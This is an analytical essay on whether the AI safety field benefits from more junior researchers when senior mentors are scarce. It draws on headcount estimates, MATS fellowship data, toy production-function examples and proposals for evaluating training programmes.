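# Does adding more AI safety researchers still help? Junior entrants, scarce mentors and the growth of the field

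## How the value of one more researcher depends on what else is scarce

AI safety research aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, whether through misuse or because people lose control of it. Technical researchers examine how AI models work internally, test them for dangerous abilities and try training methods that might make them more reliable. Others work on policy and governance. Funders, heads of organisations and people considering joining the field disagree about how much one more newcomer adds. Many think the field has plenty of capable beginners but too few experienced people to supervise them, so more beginners will add little until that changes. Others reply that organisations can find ways to supervise more people, that beginners will later become supervisors themselves, and that the field is far too small for its task.

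In this dispute, a junior researcher is someone who can carry out research but still needs someone else to help choose and steer it. A senior researcher can set a research direction, work without supervision and supervise others. The distinction has little to do with age. An accomplished physicist who has just moved into AI safety, for example, may be junior for a while. A mentor is a researcher who supervises a junior's project, and most mentors do this part-time alongside their own research.

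Many juniors enter through a fellowship, a selective programme of some months in which they do research under a mentor. MATS, a large fellowship based in Berkeley and London, began with a pilot in the winter of 2021–22. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026) describes applying to MATS as mostly reading mentors' project pages and deciding which projects to apply for. Such a programme can admit only as many fellows as its mentors will take on. Even so, Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that work in field-building (recruiting, training, placing or supporting researchers), expect programmes to train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026, according to a 2026 review of field-building careers by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice.

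### How many people work in the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed public count. It uses full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one. McAleese had estimated about 400 full-time equivalents for 2022, 300 of them in technical research. The estimate for 2025 was about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The 2022 figure agrees with an estimate by 80,000 Hours in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023), which was around 400 people, three quarters of them technical, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. 80,000 Hours also estimated, with low confidence, that some 800 more people worked in complementary roles.

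McAleese built the 2025 figure from a list of organisations, making what the post calls an intuitive guess for each one after looking at its team page, LinkedIn and research output. The technical list has 67 active organisations with a total of 604 full-time equivalents. Some of the apparent growth since 2022 reflects better coverage, because the newer list includes more organisations.

The count errs in both directions. It includes organizations such as MATS and Constellation, whose staff mainly support other people's research. It probably omits more people than that, including university researchers who work on safety outside groups labeled as safety groups, and AI company employees who work on it part of the time. One reader of the post noticed that McAleese's figures for past years rose with each revision, and inferred that the true number might be 50 to 100% higher than the current figure.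 That would put the technical total between 900 and 1,200.

Nobody seems to have published a full count for 2026. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough count for the AI companies alone. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports Olson's total as about 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with about 200 of the 373 at OpenAI. McAleese had counted only 105 people at those companies, including governance staff. The two counts probably define safety work differently, since a few months of hiring can hardly explain so large a gap, and Mentat complains that Olson's definition is unclear. For the whole field, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* considers the figure of 1,100 a likely undercount and estimates "a few thousand people".

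The field has somewhere between one thousand and a few thousand people. McAleese sorted them by organisation and research area. The ratio of juniors to seniors would be more useful for judging what another junior adds, but it cannot be worked out from these counts.

### Marginal and average value

80,000 Hours argues that each additional person can make a bigger difference because so few people work on these risks. By comparison, the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. The argument is reasonable for the field as a whole, but it does not cover which kind of person to add.

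Economists would frame the question in terms of marginal value, which is what one more unit adds given everything already in place. This can differ greatly from average value, which is total output divided by the number of people producing it. A restaurant with one stove and ten cooks may serve excellent dinners, and a respectable number per cook, while an eleventh cook would add nothing. Someone deciding whether to hire that cook needs the marginal value and can't get it from the number of dinners the first ten have served.

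AI safety organisations see the same pattern in practice. 80,000 Hours reports that IAPS, a policy think tank, drew thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship but heard from only a few qualified people when it advertised a job helping to run the fellowship during the same period. Another good organiser would have helped far more than another fellowship applicant, who would have added almost nothing. METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of new AI models, is short of people rather than money. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the funds to grow many times over but was held back by the supply of talent, according to *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 金融界. METR had 35 staff at the time and was offering salaries of up to $503,000.

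### A worked example with two kinds of researcher

How a shortage of senior researchers affects the value of junior ones depends on how their work combines. The numbers below are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of the real field.

Suppose that 100 seniors can each supervise four juniors, that a supervised junior produces one unit of research a year, and that an unsupervised junior produces nothing. Output is then the number of juniors or four times the number of seniors, whichever is smaller. With 300 juniors, there are 100 free places, so an extra junior adds one unit, while an extra senior adds nothing because there is nobody left to supervise. With 600 juniors, all 400 places are full, so an extra junior adds nothing, while an extra senior adds four units by supervising four of the juniors who lack a supervisor. Average output is still about 0.67 units per junior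 (400 divided by 600), and a funder who judged by that average would keep paying for more juniors even though they added no research.

This is the strict version of the mentor-shortage view, and it rests on the assumption that a junior without a senior produces nothing. Real juniors get some way by reading, by asking one another, or with half the supervision they would like. A gentler rule allows for that:

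output = √(juniors × seniors)

With 400 juniors and 100 seniors, output is √(400 × 100), or 200 units, an average of 0.5 per junior. One more junior adds about 0.25, half the average, and one more senior adds about 1.0. A senior is therefore worth four juniors at the margin, and under this rule that ratio always equals the number of juniors per senior. Doubling the juniors to 800 while the seniors stay at 100 raises output by 41%, to about 283 units, and lowers the marginal junior's contribution to about 0.18. The number of juniors would have to quadruple from 400 to halve that contribution from its original 0.25.

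Under this rule, a shortage of senior researchers lowers the value of an extra junior researcher, but that value falls to zero only if nothing can replace supervision.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero in the strict case, one under the square-root rule, and can take any value in between. At one half, output is proportional to (juniors × seniors) ÷ (juniors + seniors). Extra juniors then always add something, but total output approaches a ceiling that only more seniors can raise. Each case in the table starts from 400 juniors and 100 seniors.

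| How far juniors can do without seniors | Gain in output from doubling the juniors to 800 | Juniors needed to match one extra senior, once there are 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (elasticity 0) | 0% | No number is enough |
| With difficulty (elasticity ½) | 11% | About 64 |
| Fairly well (elasticity 1) | 41% | About 8 |

Two people who agree on how many junior and senior researchers the field has could still disagree by a factor of eight about how many juniors one senior is worth. Much of the argument over junior entrants may be a disagreement about this number, which people on both sides tend not to state.

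Under the square-root rule, the value of one more junior depends on the ratio of juniors to seniors, not on the size of the field. If the field had ten times as many of both, 4,000 juniors and 1,000 seniors, the marginal junior would still be worth 0.25. The argument that one more junior is worth a lot because the field is small therefore depends on a further assumption, that a small field still has its easiest and most important problems left, so early researchers take those and later ones find less. This is plausible for AI safety, though new models also bring new problems, and the assumption raises the value of seniors as much as that of juniors.

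### What a supervisor's time costs

The discussion so far has left out the time that supervision takes. A senior who spends an afternoon on a junior's project can't spend it on something else. 80,000 Hours describes a field with many early-career people and few seasoned managers, in which experienced staff sometimes have to manage even though they would contribute more in another role. A junior's net value is therefore their current output minus what the senior would otherwise have done with those hours, plus whatever the junior contributes later.

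In another illustrative case, a senior researcher working 40-hour weeks would produce four units of research a year, or 0.1 units for each weekly hour. A junior who produces one unit but needs six hours a week of the senior's time reduces the senior's output by 0.6 units, for a net gain of 0.4. A newer junior might produce half a unit and need ten hours a week, which reduces the senior's output by a full unit. The field would then produce half a unit less research this year than if that junior had not joined.

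Whether the net effect is positive also depends on the mentor. A senior who would otherwise produce eight units a year loses 1.2 of them by mentoring for six hours a week, so even the good junior's net contribution is minus 0.2. The mentors juniors would most like to learn from are therefore the ones who lose the most research by teaching them. The research lost falls in proportion to the hours spent mentoring. If a research manager, who plans and coaches projects without leading their scientific content, takes over half of the six hours, the senior loses half as much, although the manager's time then has to be counted too. If a mentor has no free places, taking on one junior displaces another junior's project rather than the mentor's own research, and the loss is whatever the displaced junior would have achieved.

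A junior researcher's later work can easily outweigh a bad first year. Suppose a junior lowers the field's net output by half a unit in the first year, and one such junior in ten later works for five years as a senior, producing four units a year. The expected later gain is 0.1 × 5 × 4, or two units, for a net gain of 1.5 units. A one-in-forty chance of becoming such a senior would be enough to break even. On these numbers, it is hard to argue against taking on juniors, even ones who slow their mentors down.

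Two things can undo the result. First, the gain arrives late, so someone who expects the decisive research to happen within the next year or two will give it little weight and be left with the minus 0.5. Second, the junior might have become a senior without the mentor's investment, perhaps through a doctorate or a job at an AI company, in which case most of the two units would have come anyway.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

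Whether the real field is closer to the top or the bottom of the table depends on how replaceable supervision is. If research managers, fellow juniors or better-designed projects can do much of a senior's work, extra juniors keep most of their value. But these substitutes may not be able to supply judgement about which questions deserve work, if that is what the field lacks.

The speed at which juniors become seniors matters just as much, because each promotion eases the shortage by adding a senior and leaving one fewer junior to supervise. In the square-root example, if 40 of the 400 juniors became seniors, output would rise by 12% without anyone new entering the field. The right decisions also depend on whether the shortage lasts two years or ten.

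All of these examples treat juniors as interchangeable, but juniors differ in how much they can contribute. 80,000 Hours describes talent as heavy-tailed, with top performers far more productive than their peers, and reports that employers often see a large gap between the best candidate and the next. If programmes already pick the strongest applicants first, the next person they admit will be weaker than the average participant, and the record of past fellows will overstate the benefits of expanding. If selection is mostly guesswork, the people programmes now turn away may be nearly as good as the ones they take.

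## The claim that senior supervision is the bottleneck

The case against adding juniors assumes that juniors need supervision to do useful work, that a senior can supervise only a few of them well, that the field cannot train or hire seniors quickly, and that money does not remove the limit. If all four assumptions hold strictly, the field resembles the worked example with 600 juniors and 400 places, where another junior adds nothing.

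The claim dates back to the early days of MATS, when an organiser reportedly told someone who hoped for a competitor at MIT that only one of the two programmes could survive, because only about 15 people were capable of this kind of mentoring. That figure is second-hand, and nobody explained where it came from. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, has given a similar reason why the programme speeds up people who are already close to the field instead of converting newcomers. He says that producing a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a small group of mentors.

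Most of the evidence comes from two rounds of interviews. For *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others. John Teichman held 23 more for MATS Research in the last quarter of 2025. His report gives the clearest version of the bottleneck claim, which is that many talented juniors are arriving but organisations lack senior people to supervise them, so employers mostly hire people who need little supervision. These employers give most weight to the opinion of a trusted colleague who has worked with the candidate, because a bad hire would use up supervision they cannot spare. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed about three years of writing on hiring needs and also concluded that juniors are plentiful while senior mentors and research managers are scarce.

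These sources are less independent than they look. Żurek relies heavily on Teichman for this point, though the review also cites research by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. Teichman chose organisations according to MATS's own picture of the field and calls the result a synthesis of impressions. The 2024 report presents anonymous interviews as a consensus without giving the number of interviewees who held each view. Kidd co-wrote that report, helped edit Teichman's and commented on Żurek's draft. Hiring managers know why they turned people down, so their impressions deserve some weight. But the claim comes largely from MATS, whose main product is mentoring.

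### What employers wanted

The 2024 report sorts researchers into three types. A connector starts new research directions by linking theory to experiment. An iterator advances existing directions through quick rounds of experiments. An amplifier manages people and projects, with enough technical knowledge to follow the work. The table shows which type yams and colleagues found most in demand.

| Employer or funder in 2024 | Wanted most | Wanted next |
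|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Funders of independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Employers' hiring needs in 2024 fit the bottleneck claim only in part. Organisations approaching 20 staff needed amplifiers to help manage people and research, as one would expect if supervision is scarce. Company safety teams, however, wanted experienced iterators to work through a backlog of experiments. Few employers wanted another connector without a strong record, since most small organisations already had one in their founder. Overall, employers felt short of managers and of people who could run experiments with little guidance, and much less short of people with new ideas.

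By late 2025, most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily experimental work. He still found a strong preference for iterators. MATS has not formally checked how well the 2024 findings held up.

### How much supervision juniors need

In MATS's Winter 2023–24 programme, about 20 mentors supervised 63 fellows. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in their retrospective that the median fellow's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them. For 38% of fellows, mentoring was the most valuable part of the programme, and half of the others named their peers. One fellow, whose meetings had shrunk to 20 or 30 minutes a week by the end, described doing the project mostly alone with help from other people.

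Two hours a week is modest, and fellows evidently got some of what they needed from one another. But the programme had accepted only 15% of applicants, so less carefully chosen juniors might need more supervision.

The need for supervision also varies with the kind of work. Yams and colleagues judged that even inexperienced iterators can contribute a good deal to a team with many experiments to run, while inexperienced connectors tend to contribute little. Supervision matters most when the work is choosing the question. Teichman's interviewees described research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and scope them well, as perhaps the hardest skill to develop. Some thought three-month fellowship projects were too short to distinguish researchers who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision.

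### How many juniors a senior can supervise

Teichman reports that quality suffers when a senior takes on too many juniors, but doesn't say how many is too many. In January 2026, on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd described people at OpenAI managing 10 to 20 others and said he believed one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 direct reports. That team was tripling in size every year.

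Eighteen is far more than the four juniors per senior in the worked example, but these employees had passed a very selective hiring process. One senior can apparently oversee many people if they need little supervision. Kidd offered the numbers as a reason for that selectivity. Managers with this many people to oversee ask whether a candidate justifies the extra work and whether that person could soon manage others.

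For fellows, the better evidence is a survey of the Winter 2023–24 mentors. When asked what they would have given up to take one more fellow, 95% said progress on their own projects, while only 20% said time with their other fellows. Most had received fewer fellows than they had asked for, so they were not yet at capacity.

### Whether money removes the limit

They received fewer because money was short. MATS lacked funds that winter and lowered its recommended stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which let it accept about 18 more fellows than it could have at the old rate. The smallest organisations interviewed in 2024 were also generally short of money.

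Conditions have changed since then. Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that hiring managers have the money and a clear need but find that applicants "are not at our bar". METR's difficulty in hiring at high salaries, described earlier, fits this account. Teichman also found that supervisors were scarce even where funding existed, though he found that some larger organisations could supervise more people but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits.

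Many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, despite acceptance rates that are often below 3%, according to Żurek, whose research on this was still unpublished. If so, neither money nor mentors' time stopped those programmes from admitting one more fellow. Selectors presumably thought the next applicant was too weak, or could not tell whether they were good enough. Żurek notes that reviewers with thousands of applications have very little time for each, and that even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well.

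### Willing mentors and excellent mentors

If mentors were the limit, we would expect MATS to accept nearly everyone who applied to mentor. It accepted all of them in Summer 2022. For Winter 2026 it accepted 27%, according to Kidd in the comments on his November 2025 post, *AI safety undervalues founders*. The post reports that mentor applications were growing by 50% a year, while the number of people working in research grew by 25%. At those rates, mentor applications per researcher rise by 20% a year.

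Kidd said on the podcast Into AI Safety that 275 people applied to mentor at MATS for Summer 2026 and that MATS rejected about 80% of them. About 30 advisers reviewed the applications. MATS accepted roughly the top tenth outright, rejected the bottom 40%, and chose among the rest based on earlier ratings, merit and the need to cover a range of research directions. Kidd considered at least 100 of the rejected applicants, perhaps 150, good enough to mentor, and has passed such names to other programmes for some years.

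If each of these mentors took three fellows, about the Winter 2023–24 average, they could supervise another 300 to 450 people. That would add considerably to the roughly 2,000 fellows expected across all programmes in 2026, although some of these mentors have probably found places elsewhere already.

In the same conversation, Kidd still called mentoring the main bottleneck in AI safety. In a 2026 exchange about evaluating training programmes, he explained that this is because strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows, though on his account plenty of people are willing to mentor. He added that mentors volunteer their time and that the top ones want to work only with the best applicants.

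Both halves may well be true, but they support a weaker claim than the original. A programme that turns away mentors it considers good enough has enough mentors but lacks something else, such as money, staff or space, or it prefers to spend what it has on the best mentors. The shortage of excellent mentors makes an extra junior nearly worthless only if juniors learn and produce far less under good ones. MATS collects ratings of its mentors, but no published comparison seems to show how large that difference is.

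The shortage of senior supervision is probably worse in permanent jobs than in fellowships. A mentor gives a fellow a few hours a week for one season, whereas an employer is responsible for someone's work for years and has to provide a manager throughout. That would explain how MATS can have mentors to spare while Teichman's hiring managers have no time to train anyone. It also means extra fellowship places will do little to increase employment unless fellows finish able to work more independently.

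### Ways to stretch supervision

Using research managers is the most developed attempt to make better use of each senior researcher's time. MATS tried this in autumn 2023 with the fellows of Ethan Perez, a prominent mentor. A manager met each fellow every week, asked about progress, obstacles, computing needs and feedback for him, and sent Perez a written summary. Perez said the notes gave him almost all the value of his own individual check-ins.

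MATS extended the scheme to most mentors that winter and asked them how valuable it had been. According to Rocket and colleagues, the median mentor valued it at $3,000, felt they had accomplished 10% more because of it, and gained four productive hours over ten weeks. The median fellow valued it at $1,000, and fellows also reported accomplishing 10% more.

The four hours saved would hardly make room for another fellow. A mentor who spends two hours a week with each of three fellows uses about 60 hours over the programme, so a fourth would take about 20 more. The saving may be small partly because 57% of mentors would probably not have done the manager's work themselves. The managers mostly gave fellows support they would otherwise have gone without, which is useful but does not free up the mentor's time.

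Good research managers are also among the scarcest senior staff, according to Żurek, even though they don't need to be great researchers. Of the Winter 2023–24 mentors who had a manager, 40% suggested that the manager could use more research experience.

Experienced people from other fields might fill some of these posts. Yams and colleagues thought that the wider labour market had a good supply of amplifiers, and that organisations often successfully hired amplifiers who had little background in AI safety. Yet 18 professionals interviewed in 2026, with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law, policy and operations, described great difficulty moving into the field. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Several interviewees involved in hiring described screening questions that tested familiarity with the AI safety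 community more than professional skill.

Most of the 18 came forward after an earlier article about hiring problems, so people with bad experiences are probably overrepresented. Employers also had reason to be cautious, as one organisation found that candidates with impressive operational careers did surprisingly badly in work trials. Few people from law or operations, however senior, could supervise a technical project. They could take over planning, hiring and management, which would give researchers more time to supervise, but someone would still have to judge the research.

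New organisations would create more places where juniors can work. Kidd wants the field to grow 10 to 100 times in eight years. That would take annual growth of 33 to 78%, compared with the 25% he reports. He argues that founders and training programmes are the main constraint and that the field gives founders too little status and help. A critic who replied to his post agreed that more people should start organisations but rejected this reason, arguing that large existing employers can already absorb a great deal of talent. The critic also expected inexperienced founders to drift into selling vaguely safety-related products to AI companies.

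A new organisation also needs a senior researcher to lead it. If that person leaves a job supervising others, the field has a new employer but one fewer supervisor, at least until the organisation grows. The gain is clearer when the founder was working alone or comes from outside the field.

Research bounties are meant to reduce the need for supervision. In one proposal, researchers would post open questions on a public website, funders would attach prizes, and anyone could submit an answer. The limit would then be money rather than mentors. Neel Nanda, who mentors for MATS, replied that checking answers takes a lot of time and that it is hard to state a problem precisely while keeping what makes it important. He expected an hour of his time to produce more research if he spent it mentoring than if he spent it on bounties.

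Another version of the proposal needs no expert judges. A funder would bet that no paper answering the question will reach a set number of citations, and researchers who had written one would bet against the funder shortly before publishing it. That saves reviewing time, but payment could take a year, and citations favour people with academic connections. Both kinds of bounty pay only after the work is done. One would-be researcher pointed out that people without savings cannot risk nine months of unpaid work for a probable £60,000. Bounties seem best suited to narrow questions whose answers are easy to check, which are also the questions AI is most likely to take over.

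### AI tools and the demand for juniors

AI tools could do part of a mentor's work. A student working outside any research institution reported that AI systems gave quick feedback, summarised the literature and helped develop experiments, but did not replace a mentor. Teichman's interviewees had noticed that experienced engineers recognise and correct badly designed AI-written code, while juniors often accept it and end up with programs that have to be rewritten. Juniors therefore lack the judgement they need to use these tools well.

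The same tools can also do juniors' work. The organisations Teichman interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, March 2026) predicted a faster change, with AI handling nearly all well-specified technical work, such as running an experiment with fixed settings, within 6 to 12 months. Africa expected that turning a vague worry into a precise question and deciding which directions matter would remain human work for at least 18 months, and therefore advised funders to invest in senior researchers with good taste instead of paying people to implement ideas. *Monday AI Radar 19*, a newsletter from the same spring, included the assessment that AI could already largely automate the kind of empirical problem one might give a junior PhD student.

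Africa suggested that mathematical and theoretical work might lag 6 to 12 months behind experimental work, but progress has since been fast even in those areas. When the note was written, the best model solved 37.5% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. By September, models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). These problems are already stated and have answers that can be checked, so the result is little evidence of whether models can choose a research question.

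In the earlier example with two kinds of researcher, AI agents that carry out instructions well would count as many extra juniors. They lower the value of one more human junior and raise the value of a senior. Seniors also give up more research for each hour they spend mentoring a fellow, because they could use that hour to direct a team of agents. This may be the best current argument for the bottleneck claim, and it does not depend on how many people apply to mentor.

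The claim applies less to juniors who can direct AI agents themselves. Kidd thinks young people have a good chance of excelling with the newest tools because they use them constantly. He expects amplifiers, who are strong managers, to be the most sought-after type within a year or two, whereas Teichman's interviewees expected connectors, who contribute original ideas, to gain. They disagree about which skill will be scarcer, but on either view, juniors whose main strength is running experiments that someone else has planned have the most to lose.

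## Whether training programmes add researchers or only move them

Fellowships ease the shortage of senior researchers if they turn juniors into researchers who need little supervision, but they add much less if they mostly pick people who were about to enter the field anyway, however many of their graduates find jobs. MATS is the best programme to examine because it is large and has published more about its results than most.

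### How MATS works

A panel chooses the mentors, who then choose the fellows. Each mentor leads a stream, a group of projects on one research agenda, alone or with others. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's application records, describes the Summer 2026 round. About 2,200 people applied. An AI model screened them, then scored the remaining applicants' research, technical and soft skills. About 600 went on to apply to particular streams and were ranked within each one. Around 120 people received offers and 63 more went on a waiting list. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, mentors often hold interviews or set work tests, and MATS makes the final match from the mentors' and applicants' rankings.

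Fellows then do research full-time for 10 to 12 weeks. They develop a research direction with their mentor and work more independently over time, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page. A research manager supports them throughout. At the end they can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of their work. About 75% continue, and MATS estimates that the extension makes up about 60% of fellows' total time in the programme. The extension partly addresses the doubts Teichman's interviewees had about three-month projects.

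After that, fellows look for jobs, start organisations or carry on independently. MATS reports that 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security.

The Summer 2026 MATS cohort was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site. In autumn 2026 MATS began moving to three cohorts a year. Żurek estimates in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from technical research fellowships across all programmes in 2026, and guesses that policy fellowships will add several hundred.

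These numbers are large for such a small field. If the field has 3,000 people and grows by 25% a year, the rate Kidd gives for research, it gains a net 750 people in a year. Even if all of them came from fellowships, most of the year's graduates would have to replace someone who left, return to their studies, work without an employer or do something else. Some people attend more than one fellowship, which reduces the gap between the number of graduates and the field's growth but probably does not close it.

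### When a placement enlarges the field

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety audited 17 training programmes and proposed a two-part test: a placement enlarges the field only if the person would not otherwise have entered it and the post would not otherwise have gone to someone equally good. If either condition fails, the programme has only changed who works where.

Suppose 100 fellows find jobs, 40 of them would not otherwise have entered the field, and 25 of the posts would otherwise have stayed empty or gone to someone weaker. If the two conditions are independent, both hold for 40% of the 25 posts, or 10 placements. The number could be as high as 25 if all of those posts went to people who would not otherwise have entered, or as low as zero if they all went to people who would have entered anyway. It may well be below 10, because the posts that are hardest to fill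 probably go to the strongest fellows, who were also the most likely to enter without help.

The cost of adding a researcher depends heavily on how many placements are net additions. For Summer 2027, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing. If 75% of fellows find jobs in the field, that is about $58,000 per placement. If 10 of every 100 placements are net additions, it is about $580,000 per researcher added. These figures exclude housing, staff, the extension and mentors' time. The research that fellows do during the programme is a separate benefit.

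The test is only approximate. A candidate who loses a job to a fellow may take another post that would have stayed empty, so the field still gains someone. But a fellow who is slightly better than the runner-up counts as a whole extra researcher, although the field gains only the difference between them.

Whether the second condition holds depends on why organisations don't employ more people. If headcount or supervision limits the number of posts, a fellow who gets one usually keeps someone else out. If posts stay open because no applicant is good enough, as Kidd and METR report, a fellow who is good enough fills a post that would otherwise have stayed open. Data on how long vacancies last and how often employers re-advertise them would help to settle this, but nobody seems to have published any. The closest evidence comes from 80,000 Hours, which noted that in 15 of its headhunting placements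 the organisation hired someone it was not otherwise considering. Programmes could ask each employer that hires a fellow what it would have done if that person had not applied.

### What former fellows report

The most detailed evidence on the first condition is a 2024 survey by MATS of alumni from its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of about 157 alumni, 72 (46%) replied. Among those, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. The true share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if nobody who ignored the survey was working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. The newer figure of 75% suggests that those who replied were not very unusual, though it also covers later cohorts.

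None of this shows what the same people would have done without MATS. The survey's question about publications comes closer. MATS reports that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. But only 68% of the alumni, about 49 people, had published any alignment research, so the 78% presumably refers to them. That would be about 38 people, just over half of everyone who answered. MATS does not separate "possibly" from "probably", and the most common kind of publication was a post on the discussion site LessWrong. In answer to a further question, 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

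Of the alumni who had got past a first job interview, 49% said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them a credential that employers could recognise. Better skills make someone more useful in any post. A credential may only help its holder get a job ahead of someone equally able, although it can also help an employer notice someone they would have missed.

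In the survey, 30% of alumni also said they would have attended without any stipend. The auditor considered this possibly the most significant result, because people keen enough to do a fellowship unpaid would probably have found their own way into the field. That is plausible, but people might also be willing to work unpaid because they expected to learn a lot that they could not learn elsewhere. The answer shows that MATS could have attracted these people for less money, but not where they would have gone if MATS had not existed.

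Other programmes provide even less evidence. None of the 17 in the audit had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and none had specified its measures of success before a cohort began. Two gave the response rate behind their results, and one gave a full cost per outcome. The highest placement figure, 90% from a fellowship called LASR Labs, appeared only in recruitment posts. AI Safety Camp, one of the oldest and cheapest programmes, had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, including the warning that participants were already interested in AI safety and might not have needed the camp.

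Some of the missing evidence may be private. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. He also said that MATS was working on an updated analysis of its impact, which does not seem to have appeared yet. ML4Good, which runs shorter training courses, responded to the audit by publishing its own assessment, and plans to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

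### Comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off

Programmes could learn more about their effect by tracking the applicants they rejected. The auditor suggested a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who scored just above the cut-off for admission with those who scored just below it, since the two groups should be almost equally able. If 70% of those just above the cut-off were working full-time on AI safety 18 months later, but only 50% of those just below it, the programme would probably explain most of the gap. Programmes already hold application scores, and LinkedIn shows where most people work, so the study could use past cohorts without a new survey. Programmes would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data.

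The comparison is fair only if selectors cannot reliably tell apart the people close to the line. Chan's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) provides some evidence that they cannot. In an exercise it includes, an anonymous senior researcher listed 60 juniors they had met before 2021, guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, and rated how promising each seemed now. On a ten-point scale, the average change was only 0.05, but the standard deviation was 1.37, and most scores fell between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked strongest had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The exercise is suggestive at best, because the researcher reconstructed the first ratings from memory and those ratings concern a single meeting instead of a formal application.

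*MATS fellow selection* offers better evidence, because it compares applications with the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows. In three cohorts, everything in the application together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the differences in those ratings. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how well fellows did afterwards. Only admitted fellows have mentor ratings, and they had all passed the same selection stages, so applications would probably predict more across the full range of applicants. Selectors can evidently recognise a weak application, since the lowest scorers among the 600 or so people who reached the final stage in Summer 2026 almost never appeared on any stream's ranking.

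Rejected applicants near the admissions cutoff are probably almost as good as admitted ones. That makes them a reasonable comparison group and suggests that a programme could add a few places without admitting noticeably weaker people.

The design would still be awkward to apply to MATS. The final decision has no single cut-off, since every stream ranks its own applicants. The earlier stage, which about 600 people passed, has a clearer one, but those who only just passed had hardly any chance of a place, so comparing them with those who just missed it would show little difference. Comparing accepted applicants with those on the waiting list is more promising. This would somewhat overstate the benefit of MATS, because mentors preferred the people they accepted, but it would be much better than having no comparison.

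Sample size is another difficulty. With 60 people on each side of the line, about 60% of them working in the field, the margin of error on the difference would be around 18 percentage points. A worthwhile effect of 15 points could easily go undetected. With 600 on each side, the margin shrinks to about 6 points, so several programmes would have to pool their data.

Many applicants rejected by MATS join another fellowship, or apply again and get in. Comparing MATS fellows with them would show what MATS adds when the other programmes exist. A funder of MATS needs to know this marginal value, but it could be close to zero even if fellowships as a whole bring many people into the field.

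### Speed, screening and the strongest fellows

Kidd objects that MATS mainly aims to get people into the field sooner, including those who would have entered it eventually. He also argues that anyone who could go straight to a good safety organisation would presumably do so, since a fellowship pays less and carries less prestige. This is a good reason to doubt that all fellows would have found jobs immediately, though many might have found them within a year.

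The value of getting people into the field sooner depends on how soon the important work has to happen. In the example of 100 placements, 60 people would have entered anyway. If they all arrive six months sooner, and a quarter of them fill posts that would otherwise have been empty, the field gains 7.5 years of research. The 10 net additions would contribute 50 years if each stayed for five, but only 20 over the next two years. Faster entry is therefore the smaller benefit, but it matters more relative to the net additions if little time remains. It is also easy to measure, because the comparison around the cut-off could record how long people took to find their first job.

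Programmes also help employers screen candidates, since a mentor can give the trusted opinion that Teichman's hiring managers look for. The auditor agreed that this has value even when a placement adds no one to the field, and suggested asking employers what they would have spent to find the same person.

New organisations are harder to account for in a study of careers. MATS reports that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups. A founder creates a new post, so the only doubt is whether they would have founded something anyway. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland thought that the research agenda at Timaeus, another organisation founded by alumni, would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later. One organisation that employs dozens of researchers could matter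 more than a great many ordinary placements, but the evidence that MATS caused it is the founder's own account.

Someone who has worked on selection for ML4Good thinks a course for 15 people exists mainly for the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 together. A study of people near the cut-off would not include those three. The auditor answered that the strongest applicants are the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the least difference to them.

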